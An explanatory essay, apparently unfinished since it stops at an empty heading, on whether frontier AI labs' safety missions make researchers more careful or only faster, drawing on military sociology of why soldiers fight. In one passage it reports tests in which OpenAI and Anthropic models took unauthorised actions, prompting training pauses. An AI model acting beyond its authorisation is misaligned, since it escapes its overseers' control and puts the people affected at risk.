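# Whether a shared safety mission makes AI researchers safer or only faster

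## What the question asks, and why armies are compared with AI labs

A small number of companies build the world's most capable AI models, and some of the people who founded and staff them believe that the technology could end in catastrophe. They give this belief as a reason for doing the work, arguing that somebody will build advanced AI, so it had better be people who take the danger seriously. The question is whether this belief makes researchers more careful or mainly makes them work harder at building what they fear. Sociologists and historians have argued since the 1940s over a related question, how soldiers' convictions affect their conduct.

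A *frontier lab* is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that builds the most capable AI models. Its *safety mission* is its stated purpose of making advanced AI go well for humanity. The lab uses this mission to recruit and motivate staff and to justify its decisions. If staff really hold the beliefs behind the mission, they have a *shared ideology*, which is a group's common beliefs about what is at stake and what must be done. "Ideology" is a neutral term here, for both labs and armies, and an ideology may well be true.

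Anthropic, which had a safety team before it had a product, is the clearest case of a shared safety mission. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), he said that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood them well but were still "locked in a race to get there first". Two people who remained at Anthropic then publicly agreed with parts of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads its work on alignment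 science, the study of whether AI systems really pursue what their makers intend, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He also said the company had no plan yet for aligning an AI far beyond human ability. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, wrote that the most senior employees worry most, and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

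Yet these worried people are also very productive. Olson's February 2026 column, *Anthropic's secret weapon is its cult of safety*, gave the company's own count of more than 30 products and features launched in January alone by a staff of roughly 2,000, and credited the mission with part of that pace. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described the company as "conquering the frontier while casting itself as the industry's moral conscience". Hubinger and Marks backed up a departing critic while their employer was preparing to sell shares to the public. That fits badly with the idea that the worry is insincere, which would otherwise explain how it coexists with such productivity.

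People at several AI companies share the fear. VandeHei and Allen (2026) noted in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, had voiced alarm only days before. In July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed a letter asking the US government for the means to slow AI down if needed, as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Machine learning researchers more broadly share some of the worry. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. A safety mission adds to this fear the claim that worried people should be the ones building AI. Much less is publicly known about how far staff at Google DeepMind and Meta accept that claim.

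### Capability work and safety work

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes capabilities research as work that makes AI systems generally better at any sort of task, for instance by making language models more efficient. It divides safety research into developing training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless, and testing whether those methods worked and trying to expose their limits. A lab's safety work also extends beyond research on the models' behaviour. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists protecting the models against theft and sabotage, safeguarding against dangerous use, and making proposals for policymakers.

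The two kinds of work are hard to separate. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, makes models better behaved and also easier to sell. People in the field have long argued over whether developing it was "really" safety research; Anthropic says it was. The company also holds that serious safety research needs frontier models, since many of the worst problems might appear only in systems near human level. It conceded in 2023 that this created a difficult trade-off, because research done for safety could speed up the arrival of dangerous technology. A researcher's job title is therefore a poor guide to how much their work improves safety or speeds up AI development, and it is better to look at what they do.

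### What would count as safer, and what as faster

Nobody can measure how much a given decision changes the odds of a catastrophe, so "safer" here refers to *safety-relevant conduct*: acts that outsiders can observe, that lower risk, and that require some sacrifice from the people or company performing them. One example is delaying a model's release, as Anthropic did when it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Another is halting work after an accident. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training in 2026 while they investigated tests in which their models had taken unauthorised actions. Other examples are an engineer reporting a fault shortly before a launch or refusing a task, and a company letting an independent body evaluate its models and publish the findings.

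A lab's conduct can also count against it. Fortune reports that in 2026 Anthropic, citing competition and a lack of regulation, dropped a pledge to stop training beyond a certain level of capability unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures.

The words "at some cost" matter in this definition because observers can learn about the effect of belief only when caution loses a lab money, time or standing. When the careful choice is also profitable, a lab without any convictions would make it too. Safety may not always involve such losses. Executives at both OpenAI and Anthropic have argued that safety and capability do not inherently conflict, since more powerful models also seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. Olson argues that the focus on safety made Anthropic's models more honest, and that honest models attract business customers.

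"Faster" covers both output, such as launches, code and papers, and *capability progress*, meaning gains in what AI models can do. The two often rise together, but a lab can launch thirty products built on an existing model without advancing the frontier at all, and it may advance the frontier a great deal with a single unreleased model. To judge whether the belief makes researchers safer or faster, we would need to compare them with the same people doing the same job without it. Nobody can observe that comparison directly, which is much of why the subject is difficult.

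The two outcomes are separate, so a safety mission could produce either, both or neither.

| | More capability progress | No more capability progress |
|---|---|---|
| **More safety-relevant conduct** | Staff work longer hours for the cause, and also hold back a model that fails a test | Staff keep a finished model for research and let rivals release first |
| **No more safety-relevant conduct** | Conviction supplies energy and agreement, but no launch ever moves | The mission is a slogan, and people come for the pay |

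All four cells are plausible. Coxon's complaint about Anthropic belongs in the lower left. The decision to hold back the first Claude belongs in the upper right, at least for the months it lasted. Olson's examples of mission drift, such as Google's old motto "don't be evil", belong in the lower right. Frontier labs with a safety mission say they are aiming for the upper left. A lab can also move between cells or appear in two at once. In the same season that OpenAI took steps to pause training, it told reporters that it had begun training, on August 28, a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

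### The dispute about soldiers

One school of thought holds that soldiers keep fighting, even when running away would be safer, for the sake of the few people around them. It draws on the idea of the *primary group*, which Cooley (1909), in *Primary Groups*, defined by "intimate face-to-face association and cooperation". In an army this is the squad or the crew, and in a lab it would be a research team. Several studies published just after the Second World War argued that soldiers keep fighting as long as this group stays intact. The best known is the study of the German army by the sociologists Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz. On this view, politics matters much less, and a soldier may fight stubbornly for a regime he seldom thinks about.

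The other school answers that soldiers fight for a cause. The historian Omer Bartov argued that Nazi conviction kept German troops fighting on the Eastern Front after losses had destroyed the small groups that the first school credited for their endurance. Commentators on AI have taken up this view. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book on Google DeepMind, told Olson that historians of war often maintain that armies do better when their soldiers believe the cause is noble, and that this partly explains Anthropic's speed. Altman similarly told OpenAI staff in a memo that "missionaries will beat mercenaries" when Meta tried to hire away his researchers in 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

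Later researchers found that "cohesion", the usual word for what holds a small group together, had been used for two different things. RAND's *Sexual Orientation and U.S. Military Personnel Policy*, a 2010 review by an American research institute, separates them. *Social cohesion* is the extent to which members of a group like each other, enjoy each other's company and feel emotionally close. *Task cohesion* is their shared commitment to a goal that takes the whole group's efforts. A group can have one without the other, since colleagues who avoid each other socially may still work very well together, and close friends may agree to take it easy.

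Scholars have argued over this distinction. Palm Center's *Scholars Debate Combat Motivation Of U.S. Soldiers* (2006) recounts an exchange over the invasion of Iraq, in which Leonard Wong of the Army War College stressed emotional bonds between soldiers, while Robert MacCoun of Berkeley and two co-authors replied that it is task cohesion that goes with good performance. Wong answered that he had set out to explain why soldiers keep going, not how well they fight. Likewise, the reason people at AI labs give for coming to work may explain little about what they produce.

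Task cohesion is also different from belief in a cause. A squad can be committed to taking a hill without caring about the war, and a research team can be committed to finishing a training run on time without asking whether the model should exist. People in a frontier lab may have all three bonds, in that they like their colleagues, want the project to succeed and believe in the mission. When such a lab moves quickly, any of the three could be responsible.

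### Where the comparison breaks down

In an army, doing the task usually serves the cause. A soldier who believes in the war has a reason to fight, and so does one who cares only about his squad, so the two schools can disagree about which motive is stronger while agreeing that the behaviour they need to explain is fighting. In a lab with a safety mission, the task is to build the next model, and the cause is to prevent a disaster that such models might bring about. Doing the task often serves the cause here too, as when a better training method makes a model both safer and more useful, but at other times serving the cause may mean not building the model.

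If a noble cause makes armies perform better, and performing well in a lab means shipping models, then Mallaby's comparison bears on whether a shared mission makes researchers faster, but not directly on whether it makes them safer. The one way to reconcile a safety mission with shipping models is to believe that staying ahead of less careful rivals is the safest course. Someone who believes this can treat every launch as service to the mission, much as a soldier treats every advance. Coxon's phrase about a race describes people who think this way.

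The closer military parallel is *restraint*, which means holding back from an act that would help win but is forbidden or harmful, as when a soldier refuses to torture a prisoner for information that might save his unit. Researchers have studied whether cohesion and political teaching produce restraint as well as fighting spirit. Their findings bear more directly on whether an AI researcher who believes in the safety mission would delay a model than findings about courage under fire do. Military writers treat desertion and mutiny as proof that a unit has disintegrated, but a lab researcher who resigns in protest or refuses to work on a project may be acting on the mission as its believers said they would.

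Armies and AI labs differ in other ways too. Soldiers risk their own lives, and the danger binds them together, whereas AI researchers fear a future harm that would fall on everyone. Armies can conscript people, and a soldier who walks away can go to prison, while AI researchers choose to join a lab and may resign at any time. Researchers can also earn far more than soldiers. In his memo about missionaries, Altman told researchers that OpenAI was reviewing pay across its whole research organisation, as Gizmodo pointed out, and Anthropic's market value was about $1.76 trillion at the close of its first day as a listed company in November 2026. Employees who own shares have a financial reason to want the next launch, whatever they believe about its risks.

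### Why comparing labs cannot settle the matter

If a lab with a strong safety mission behaves differently from one with a weak mission, the difference can't simply be credited to the mission, because people who already care about safety choose labs that say they care about it. Nolan found that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, so they brought their convictions with them. A difference between groups that comes from who joined or stayed, rather than from anything the group did to its members, is called a *selection effect*.

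A hypothetical example shows how large such an effect can be. Suppose that committed researchers report 60 percent of the faults they find and everyone else reports 20 percent, wherever they work. A lab where 80 of every 100 staff are committed will report 52 percent of faults, and a lab where only 20 are committed will report 28 percent. The first lab looks nearly twice as careful, although neither lab has changed anyone's behaviour. If the first lab exchanged sixty of its committed staff for sixty of the second lab's other staff, the two labs' reporting rates would swap, but the industry as a whole would report as many faults as before.

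A lab's speed can also be wrongly credited to belief in its mission. A famous mission may attract unusually able engineers, and people may then mistake the results of their ability for the effect of belief. Strategy matters too, and Mallaby also credits Anthropic's early focus on a coding tool and business customers. Departures make the mission's effect still harder to judge. If doubters leave, the remaining staff look more convinced than the mission made them, and if the most alarmed leave, the lab loses the people most likely to object.

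Cause and effect may even be reversed. According to RAND's review, the link between cohesion and performance exists partly, and sometimes mostly, because success makes groups more cohesive and failure makes them less so. Staff at an AI lab may likewise believe in its mission more firmly because the lab is winning.

Evidence from inside a single lab partly avoids this problem. It can show how the same people acted before and after caution began to require large sacrifices, or how a team behaved when its leaders changed a rule. People who have worked at more than one lab are also useful witnesses, because they judge each lab by the same standards. Coxon is one of them, but he is only one observer, and he too chose which lab to join and when to leave.

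## The evidence that soldiers fight for their comrades

By the winter of 1944 Germany was plainly losing the war, yet most German units on the Western Front kept fighting and few of their men deserted. The Allies' psychological warfare staff, whose job was to persuade those men to surrender, wanted to know why. Two sociologists on that staff, Shils and Janowitz (1948), later argued in *Cohesion and Disintegration in the Wehrmacht in World War II* that the men fought mainly for their comrades. The comrades school still relies on that paper.

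### Why German units held together

Shils and Janowitz drew on front-line interrogations of German prisoners, longer psychological interviews behind the lines, captured documents and regular opinion polls in the prison camps. Others had used similar material before them. According to Library of Social Science's *Great Authors on World War II* (2016), Peter Weidenreich attributed German resistance to comradeship, fear, good leadership and faith in Hitler in a wartime article. Shils and Janowitz attributed it mostly to comradeship, and wrote that Nazi political convictions had sustained the army's tenacity "only to a very slight extent".

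They argued that a man under fire has every reason to look after himself, but will stay as long as his squad meets certain basic needs. It has to keep him fed and reasonably protected, give him the affection and respect of comrades and officers, make him feel strong, and settle his relationship to authority. While it does, he thinks less about his own safety. If the squad breaks up or loses touch with the units that supply it, he fears for himself again and looks for a way out.

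This account makes predictions about who gives up, and Shils and Janowitz thought the record bore them out. Deserters were often men who had never fitted into their group. Units that commanders had thrown together from stragglers and remnants late in the war gave way more easily than established ones. The German army had tried to prevent this by pulling whole divisions out of the line to absorb replacements, so that new men could get to know their squads before fighting beside them. (Bartov's objection about the Eastern Front is that losses there outran any such system.)

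The theory also offered an explanation for why much Allied propaganda failed. In polls of prisoners from the last winter of the war, most of those who recalled a leaflet theme mentioned the promise of decent treatment for anyone who surrendered, and fewer than one in ten mentioned the attacks on the Nazi leadership. Shils and Janowitz concluded that soldiers respond to appeals about things already on their minds, such as food, survival and family, and that politics was not among them.

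But the leaflets attacking the soldiers' leaders may have failed either because politics bored the men or because they believed in those leaders, and there is good evidence that many did believe. *Trends in Wehrmacht Morale*, which Janowitz himself wrote with another intelligence officer, Murray Gurfein, found that Hitler kept the loyalty of more than half the army until March 1945, two months before the surrender. It named devotion to him as one reason why men who privately despaired of victory went on resisting.

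Shils and Janowitz acknowledged soldiers' trust in Hitler, but treated it as attachment to a protective father figure rather than agreement with a political programme. That distinction is hard to maintain for a regime whose central teaching was obedience to one man. They also estimated that 10 to 15 percent of enlisted men were a "hard core" of convinced Nazis, with a higher share among junior officers and sergeants. That is about one man in a squad of ten, but in their account these men had a disproportionate influence because they set an example for weaker comrades and frightened those who might have talked of giving up.

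Even in the founding text of the view that soldiers fight for their comrades, the conviction of a few members helped hold the squad together. Similarly, if one or two people on a research team at a frontier lab believe firmly in the safety mission and set the standard for the rest, the mission could affect the team's work even if most members seldom think about it.

### What soldiers say keeps them going

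The American evidence comes from a much larger research effort. During the war, a US Army research branch under the sociologist Samuel Stouffer surveyed about half a million American soldiers, according to *What Were They Thinking?* (Ryan, 2010). Stouffer and his colleagues published the results in 1949 as *The American Soldier*. The Social Science Research Council (SSRC), which sponsored the project, says they worked from the original punched cards and from reports on more than 200 separate studies.

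Only a small part of this material concerns why men fight. The best-known table shows how enlisted infantrymen with combat experience answered when asked what had been most important in making them want to keep going and do as well as they did.

| What kept enlisted infantrymen going | Percent of answers |
|---|---|
| Ending the task | 39 |
| Solidarity with the group | 14 |
| Thoughts of home and loved ones | 10 |
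| Sense of duty and self-respect | 9 |
| Self-preservation | 6 |
| Idealistic reasons | 5 |
| Vindictiveness | 2 |
| Leadership and discipline | 1 |
| Miscellaneous | 14 |

Writers often cite this survey as proof that soldiers fight for their comrades. Comrades did outrank ideals by nearly three to one, but both came far behind the wish to get the war finished. That wish sounds more like task cohesion than affection for one's squad, and much of it was probably homesickness, since nobody was going home until the war was won. The comrades reading owes much to Shils, who reinterpreted the surveys in a 1950 essay and put the primary group at the centre. Even he warned, in a passage quoted in Moskos's *The Sociology of Combat*, that it would be a mistake to think the soldiers' "tacit patriotism" had played no significant part.

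Answers also depend on who is asked and how. When the researchers asked officers what motivated their men, the officers named leadership and discipline 19 percent of the time, while the men themselves did so 1 percent of the time. Dinter, who wrote on the psychology of battle, pointed out that the figure for the group rose from 14 percent to 80 percent when the questions were less direct, such as how soldiers regarded a dishonourable discharge or whether they took pride in their unit. If indirect questions can reveal that much attachment to the group, the 5 percent who volunteered an ideal may be just as poor a measure of attachment to the cause.

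Memoirs give yet another ranking. *Motivational Factors in Combat*, an American study that coded the contents of 20 war memoirs, found that duty, honour and country came first for American ground troops and the primary group came first for German ones, nearly the reverse of what national stereotypes would predict. Twenty books are a tiny sample, and memoirists have had years to decide what their war was about, but the order is different enough that we should be cautious about treating any one ranking as soldiers' true motives. Soldiers may also name both comrades and cause, as they did in Iraq, where they told Wong and his colleagues about their buddies and about freedom and democracy.

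*Sociology and the Military Establishment* (Janowitz, 1959) reports that Stouffer's team decided the best single predictor of how a man behaves in combat is that he is a soldier and not a civilian. This conclusion supports neither school. The army puts him where he must either fight or take the punishment. The organisation needs some motivated people to function, but not everyone has to be motivated, and its members need not be friends or share a philosophy. A frontier lab can compel its staff much less. It can dismiss people or withhold pay, but it has to rely more on whatever makes them want to stay.

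In *Men Against Fire* (1947), S. L. A. Marshall, a newspaperman who became an Army combat historian, claimed that fewer than a quarter of the American troops in a typical engagement fired their weapons. Janowitz repeated the figure without questioning it, and described Marshall's method as group interviews straight after combat and direct observation of battles. Marshall's explanation supported the view that soldiers fight for their comrades. He thought an infantryman keeps going because he knows a comrade is near, so men who worked a machine gun together kept firing, while a rifleman alone in his hole often did nothing.

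Historians now doubt that Marshall had any data behind his ratio of soldiers who fired their weapons. When Roger Spiller went through Marshall's papers in the 1980s, he found no sign that Marshall had ever counted who fired, and an officer who had accompanied Marshall to many of the interviews could not remember him asking. Robert Engen later read questionnaires that Canadian officers had filled in after fighting in the Second World War. Hardly any of them complained that their men would not shoot, and some complained that their men shot too much. Marshall may have been right that having comrades nearby steadies a frightened soldier, as plenty of veterans confirm, but his ratio is not evidence for it.

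### Beliefs that soldiers leave unspoken

The sociologist Charles Moskos observed combat squads in Vietnam. He spent two weeks with a paratroop squad in 1965 and six days with an infantry rifle squad in 1967, with shorter visits to others, and conducted 34 standardised interviews on the second trip. He came back sceptical of both schools.

Moskos found that the bonds between soldiers were real but more self-interested than the Second World War studies had suggested. A man helped his squad because he would need its help to survive. A careful soldier walking "on point", well ahead of a patrol, protected everyone behind him, but men often did the job carelessly so that they wouldn't get it regularly. Friends who had sworn to keep in touch for life seldom wrote once one of them had gone home. Moskos blamed much of this on the system of twelve-month tours, in which each soldier knew the date his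 own war would end.

The soldiers also didn't talk as if they were fighting for a cause. When Moskos asked why they were in Vietnam, 27 of the 34 described personal bad luck, such as being drafted or listening to a recruiting sergeant. Five mentioned stopping Communism and two had wanted to see action. They laughed at patriotic slogans. When he asked instead what the United States was doing there, 19 said it was stopping Communism, nearly always meaning that it was protecting America. Nine could give no reason even after a long discussion. When pressed on what was so bad about Communism, 12 of the 19, including one who described it as "something like the Army", said that people under it were ordered around and had no say in their own lives.

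From this Moskos developed the idea of *latent ideology*, meaning widely shared beliefs that soldiers rarely put into words, and that may not be political, but that still affect whether they fight. The men he met despised talk of defending democracy in South Vietnam, a country most of them thought worthless, but they took for granted that the United States was the best country in the world. He argued that a man's ties to his squad keep him in combat only if he accepts, at some level, that his society is worth fighting for.

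Moskos thinks such a belief is needed because all armies have squads, but some armies fight much better than others, even with similar training and equipment. A close group can also work against the organisation as easily as for it, and a squad of good friends may agree to stay out of the enemy's way. A defender of Shils and Janowitz could reply that squads differ a great deal in quality, and that an army which lets its men train together will have better squads than one which adds strangers to them. That would explain some of the variation without any appeal to belief, but it would not explain why a close squad fights instead of hiding, so Moskos's argument is stronger on this point.

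Latent ideology is very hard to test. If a soldier who praises his country has the belief, and a soldier who scoffs at the question may have it too, then no interview can show that it is missing. Moskos got his best material only by prodding, and a man pressed for a reason for risking his life may well come up with one on the spot. A proper test would compare squads that are equally close but differ in how far their members accept their society, and Moskos had no such comparison. He did find that the 20 draftees and 14 volunteers in his sample had very similar attitudes to the war, which at least suggests that what they shared did not come from having chosen to be there.

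Engineers who dismiss mission statements may still assume that their company is the right one to build advanced AI, and may never say so because nobody around them disagrees. Labs will miss this assumption if they ask engineers why they come to work, but might uncover it by asking what would happen if their company stopped and its rivals carried on.

### Who left

Desertion records avoid some of these difficulties, because they show what men did and include the ones who ran. The Union Army in the American Civil War is a particularly good case because its soldiers had a real choice about whether to stay. Fewer than half of deserters were ever caught, and executions were extremely rare, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UCLA researchers study social forces shaping human behavior during war*. About one man in ten deserted, and Hamilton College's *Heroes and Cowards* puts the total at nearly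 200,000 soldiers.

In 2003 the economists Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn used the service records of more than 30,000 white Union soldiers, in about 300 companies, to find out which men deserted or otherwise shirked. A company began with roughly a hundred men, often from the same district. Costa and Kahn could not measure affection, so they measured similarity, reasoning that men of similar backgrounds form stronger loyalties. They calculated how fragmented each company was by birthplace and by occupation, using the index 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + …), where each s is the share of the company in one category. The index is the chance that two men picked at random come from different categories. It is 0 if everyone was born in the same place, 0.5 if the company divides evenly between two places, and 0.75 if it divides evenly among four. They also measured how much the men's ages varied.

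They measured ideology indirectly, by signs such as how strongly a man's home county had voted for Abraham Lincoln in 1860 and whether he had volunteered early in the war. They accounted for morale separately, using the Union's recent victories and defeats.

Soldiers were less likely to shirk when the men in their company had similar origins, occupations and ages. Ideology and morale also mattered, but less than the make-up of the company. In a 2008 book, Costa and Kahn extended the work to 41,000 soldiers, 6,000 of them black, and estimated that group loyalty mattered twice as much as ideology in preventing desertion, as the Los Angeles Times reported.

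This is the strongest evidence that soldiers fight for their comrades, because it covers tens of thousands of men and doesn't rely on their own accounts of their motives. Still, the factor of two is less secure than the finding that both things mattered. A county's vote is a crude measure of what one volunteer from that county believed, and crude measures tend to make an influence look weaker than it is. Similarity may also reflect more than loyalty. Someone who deserted a company of his neighbours would have had to face their families at home, so fear of disgrace could produce the same pattern. Neighbours also tend to share opinions, so some of the effect attributed to comradeship may come from a common view of the war.

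A more basic problem is that studies that question only serving soldiers leave out those who deserted. Suppose that half of a hundred men believe in the war, and that 5 of the believers and 20 of the others desert. A researcher who interviews the remaining 75 may hear from all of them that they are staying for their friends. Belief made the men four times less likely to desert, but the interviews would not show this. Stouffer's infantrymen and Moskos's squads were both made up of men who had not left.

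The US Army compared some imprisoned soldiers who had gone absent without leave with other soldiers. *What the Soldier Thinks*, its wartime digest of survey findings, scored men for zeal, meaning effort beyond obedience. The top group included 52 percent of paratroopers, rangers and aircrew, 45 percent of a cross section of enlisted men, and 28 percent of the imprisoned absentees. Zeal is not the same as belief in the war, and time in a military prison could easily lower it. The gap still confirms that men who leave differ from men who stay, so answers from one group can't replace answers from the other.

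A survey at a lab with a safety mission could have the opposite bias. Some people, like Coxon, leave because they care about the cause, so a survey of the colleagues who remain might understate how much it matters to AI researchers.

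## The evidence that soldiers fight for a cause

The prisoners whom Shils and Janowitz relied on had surrendered to the Western Allies late in the war, but most German soldiers fought in the east, against the Soviet Union. Bartov (1991), in *Hitler's Army*, argued that the theory that soldiers fight for their comrades fails there. Losses on the Eastern Front destroyed the small groups that were supposed to keep men fighting, yet the army fought with more determination than before. He proposed that belief in Nazism, brutal discipline and permission to abuse civilians held it together instead.

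### An army without squads

About three million German soldiers invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. By the following March their army had suffered more than a million casualties, and by March 1945 more than six million, double the number who had set out.

Combat units fared even worse than these totals suggest. Bartov followed three of them closely. The 18th Panzer Division went in with about 17,000 men and had lost over half that number in battle by the end of the first winter. The Grossdeutschland Regiment, an elite unit of 6,000, returned from its last operation that winter with three officers and about thirty men. In the 12th Infantry Division, one company contained soldiers from seventeen units.

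The German army expected its officers to look after their men almost as fathers, but the officers didn't last either. One Grossdeutschland company changed commander ten times in under four months in 1943. Friedrich Haag, a company commander, wrote in July 1942 that men fell beside him and begged him to write home, and he didn't even know their names. The system for gradually absorbing recruits among veterans from their own region had also broken down, and many replacements went straight into battle.

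The comrades theory predicts that such an army would fall apart, but it fought for three more years. Bartov also compared the two fronts and found the opposite of what the theory predicts: German soldiers put up less last-ditch resistance in the west, where losses were lighter and more squads survived.

The comparison between the two fronts is weaker evidence than it looks. As Bartov acknowledges, a soldier in the east was much less likely to survive captivity, so he had a good reason not to surrender, whatever his politics. Bartov replies that propaganda had taught the men to expect the end of civilisation if the Soviets won, which was far worse than a prison camp. But the two fears would have produced much the same behaviour, so the difference between the fronts cannot show how much of that behaviour came from Nazi teaching.

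### Discipline, licence and belief

The German army executed 48 of its own soldiers in the First World War and between 13,000 and 15,000 in the Second, when the British army executed 40. One of the Germans was a lance-corporal who had stopped to drink schnapps while his unit advanced and then fled to the rear without his weapon. By the summer of 1943, the commander of the 18th Panzer Division was telling his men to shoot comrades who spread panic, if necessary. A deserter from the 12th Infantry Division told his Soviet interrogators that mainly fear held the division together. He may have been telling them what they wanted to hear. Bartov makes the same objection to the testimony of prisoners who told the Western Allies that they cared little for Nazism.

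The same army seldom punished soldiers for what they did to Soviet civilians. In an interview, *The German Military mentality in the Soviet Union*, Bartov contrasts this with France in 1940, where German courts punished plunder and rape severely and had some men executed for armed robbery. In the Soviet Union, commanders ordered mass killings and rarely enforced their own orders against looting and random shooting. Bartov calls this a safety valve because it let men who feared their officers take out their anger on people below them, while the officers could go on demanding obedience in battle. Shared guilt also gave the men a reason to stick together.

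In Bartov's account, belief made both the discipline and the abuse of civilians possible. Soldiers accepted the ideas behind the discipline, and they had learned to regard the civilians as subhuman. Weinger notes in *Hitler's Army and Nazi Ideology* that many had grown up with Nazi teaching and that the army continued it with weekly political sessions in each company. Bartov also argues that belief kept panics from spreading. In 1943 soldiers of the 18th Panzer jumped onto vehicles and drove off at the cry of "enemy tanks", but neighbouring units held, which he attributes to their terror of a Soviet victory.

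The evidence that squads had disappeared does not, however, show which of these forces replaced them, because all three acted on the same men at the same time. Few soldiers will desert an army that shoots deserters, whether or not they believe in its cause.

The squads may also not have disappeared. Casualty figures can show that a group of old friends no longer existed, but not how quickly the survivors made new friends. Fritz (1996), in *We are Trying... to Change the Face of the World*, points out that Bartov partly conceded this in 1992, when he wrote that soldiers still felt a strong responsibility for their comrades, even those they no longer knew.

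Critics have also questioned the evidence for belief. The historian Richard Overy, whose review Weinger quotes, objected that Bartov's approach leads him to look for signs of enthusiasm. A historian who searches thousands of letters for Nazi sentiments will find plenty, and readers can't tell how many letters had none.

Three divisions may not represent an army that invaded with 136. The figures for losses and executions cover the whole army, but the picture of daily life depends on the sample, which includes Grossdeutschland, an elite unit. Small samples are common in this field because reconstructing what a division did is slow work. Shulman, in *Why Men Fight*, reviews Bartov alongside two similar books, one on a French division and one on American marines. Ben Shepherd later studied a single German security division behind the lines, and HistoryNet's *War in the Wild East* reports that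 he considered Nazi ideology as one of several influences on the army.

### What soldiers wrote home

Letters at least come from men who were still fighting. Fritz found in them much of the racial hatred that Bartov had described, but he thought hatred alone could not explain the soldiers' endurance. Many also wrote of their hope for the *Volksgemeinschaft*, or "national community", the Nazi promise of a Germany without class divisions where an ordinary man could rise. Interviews with prisoners give his view some support. When the psychologist H. L. Ansbacher questioned captured Germans, half could find nothing wrong with National Socialism, and many credited it with economic security and better schooling for poor children. These men were talking to their captors, so they had little reason to exaggerate their approval.

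Criticising the government in a letter could bring a death sentence, so the absence of criticism is weak evidence of support. Fritz replies that nobody forced soldiers to praise the regime, and that censors left many letters unopened. A greater difficulty is that an estimated forty to fifty billion letters passed to and from the front, and Fritz quotes some without counting how many express the same views. Many of his quotations come from a published collection by students who died in the war, who may have written about ideals more readily than other infantrymen.

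Both schools can also cite the same soldier. *Motivational Factors in Combat* concluded from five memoirs by German ground troops, including Guy Sajer's *The Forgotten Soldier*, that the small group mattered most. But Fritz quotes Sajer's memory that he and his comrades "could live only for the cause". Sajer also described a captain who sat with his men through the worst nights and talked to them about the new Europe they were building. The men loved him, so it is hard to tell whether they followed him out of affection or because they believed in what he told them.

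### Comradeship as part of the cause

The historian Thomas Kühne thinks that, for the soldiers in Hitler's armies, loyalty to comrades and loyalty to a cause were never separate. *Psychology of “comradeship” in Hitler’s armies* explains that his book *The Rise and Fall of Comradeship* treats comradeship as an ideal that Germans had promoted between the wars, and not simply as a feeling that develops between men in a trench. Kühne pictures it as concentric circles, with the men a soldier knew by name in the middle and the army, the fallen and the national community around them.

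A man who had absorbed this ideal could feel loyal to strangers. Kurt Kreisler, a sergeant-level soldier on the Eastern Front, wrote to his parents in the last months of the war that most of his old comrades were dead and that he was in excellent spirits. The 150 men left in his battalion had been together only a short time but had become the best of friends at once. Kühne warns that Kreisler was hardly typical, since he had been a paid Hitler Youth leader. That background supports Kühne's argument, however, because years of Nazi training had prepared Kreisler to find comrades wherever the army put him.

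Nazi teaching held that a man should give himself up to the group, so a soldier who said he was fighting only for his comrades may have been repeating that teaching. Shils and Janowitz would have counted his answer as evidence against ideology. Bartov's casualty lists are open to the same doubt. They show that men who had trained together were gone, but the ideal of devotion to the group could bind men who had met only the week before.

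In other armies, loyalty to comrades may still be separate from belief in the cause. The American soldiers Moskos met in Vietnam helped each other mainly to stay alive and seldom wrote to one another afterwards, which suggests that they were not acting on an ideal of comradeship. How far loyalty and belief overlap depends on what soldiers are taught about comrades as part of the cause.

A frontier lab could resemble either case. Researchers who say they stay for their colleagues may simply like those colleagues, or may trust them because they share the safety mission. A staff survey that offers "my colleagues" and "the mission" as alternative answers would not distinguish these reasons. It would be more useful to ask researchers whether they would feel the same about equally pleasant colleagues who thought the risks were nonsense.

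### Counting convictions in the Civil War

In *For Cause and Comrades* (1997), James McPherson, a historian of the American Civil War, examined the letters and diaries of 1,076 soldiers, 647 from the Union and 429 from the Confederacy. Neither army systematically censored its soldiers' mail. He found that 68 percent of the Union soldiers and 66 percent of the Confederates expressed patriotic motives.

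Fewer of them explained the ideas behind their patriotism. Only about one Confederate in five openly defended slavery as something he was fighting for. McPherson argued that the others took it for granted, much as Moskos found that soldiers in Vietnam took their country's superiority for granted.

McPherson acknowledged that his sample was unrepresentative. Men who couldn't write left no letters, so black soldiers, many of whom had been slaves, barely appear. The sample also includes too few immigrants and draftees, and too many officers, slaveholders and men who volunteered early in the war. Most of these biases probably raise the figure for patriotism, so two-thirds is a better estimate for literate, mostly willing soldiers than for everyone who served.

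Soldiers' decisions to re-enlist are harder to dismiss than their statements about why they fought. In 1864, when the three-year enlistments of many Union volunteers were ending, about 136,000 of them re-enlisted, knowing what combat was like. But the government offered them a large bounty and a month's leave, and a regiment could keep its identity if three-quarters of its eligible men re-enlisted. A man might therefore have signed for the Union, for the money, to see his family or because his friends were signing.

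McPherson distinguished between why men enlist, why they stay in the army and why they go forward under fire, a distinction he borrowed from the historian John Lynn. He thought conviction mattered most for enlisting and staying, and comrades mattered most under fire. Evidence from the Spanish Civil War fits this view. The German Communists who volunteered were about as committed as soldiers get, but research cited in Watson's *Culture and Combat in the Western World, 1900–1945* (2008) found that they too considered the support of others essential in battle.

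If labs work in a similar way, the safety mission could explain why someone turned down another job but have much less effect on what that person does the night before a launch.

### Testing the effect of belief

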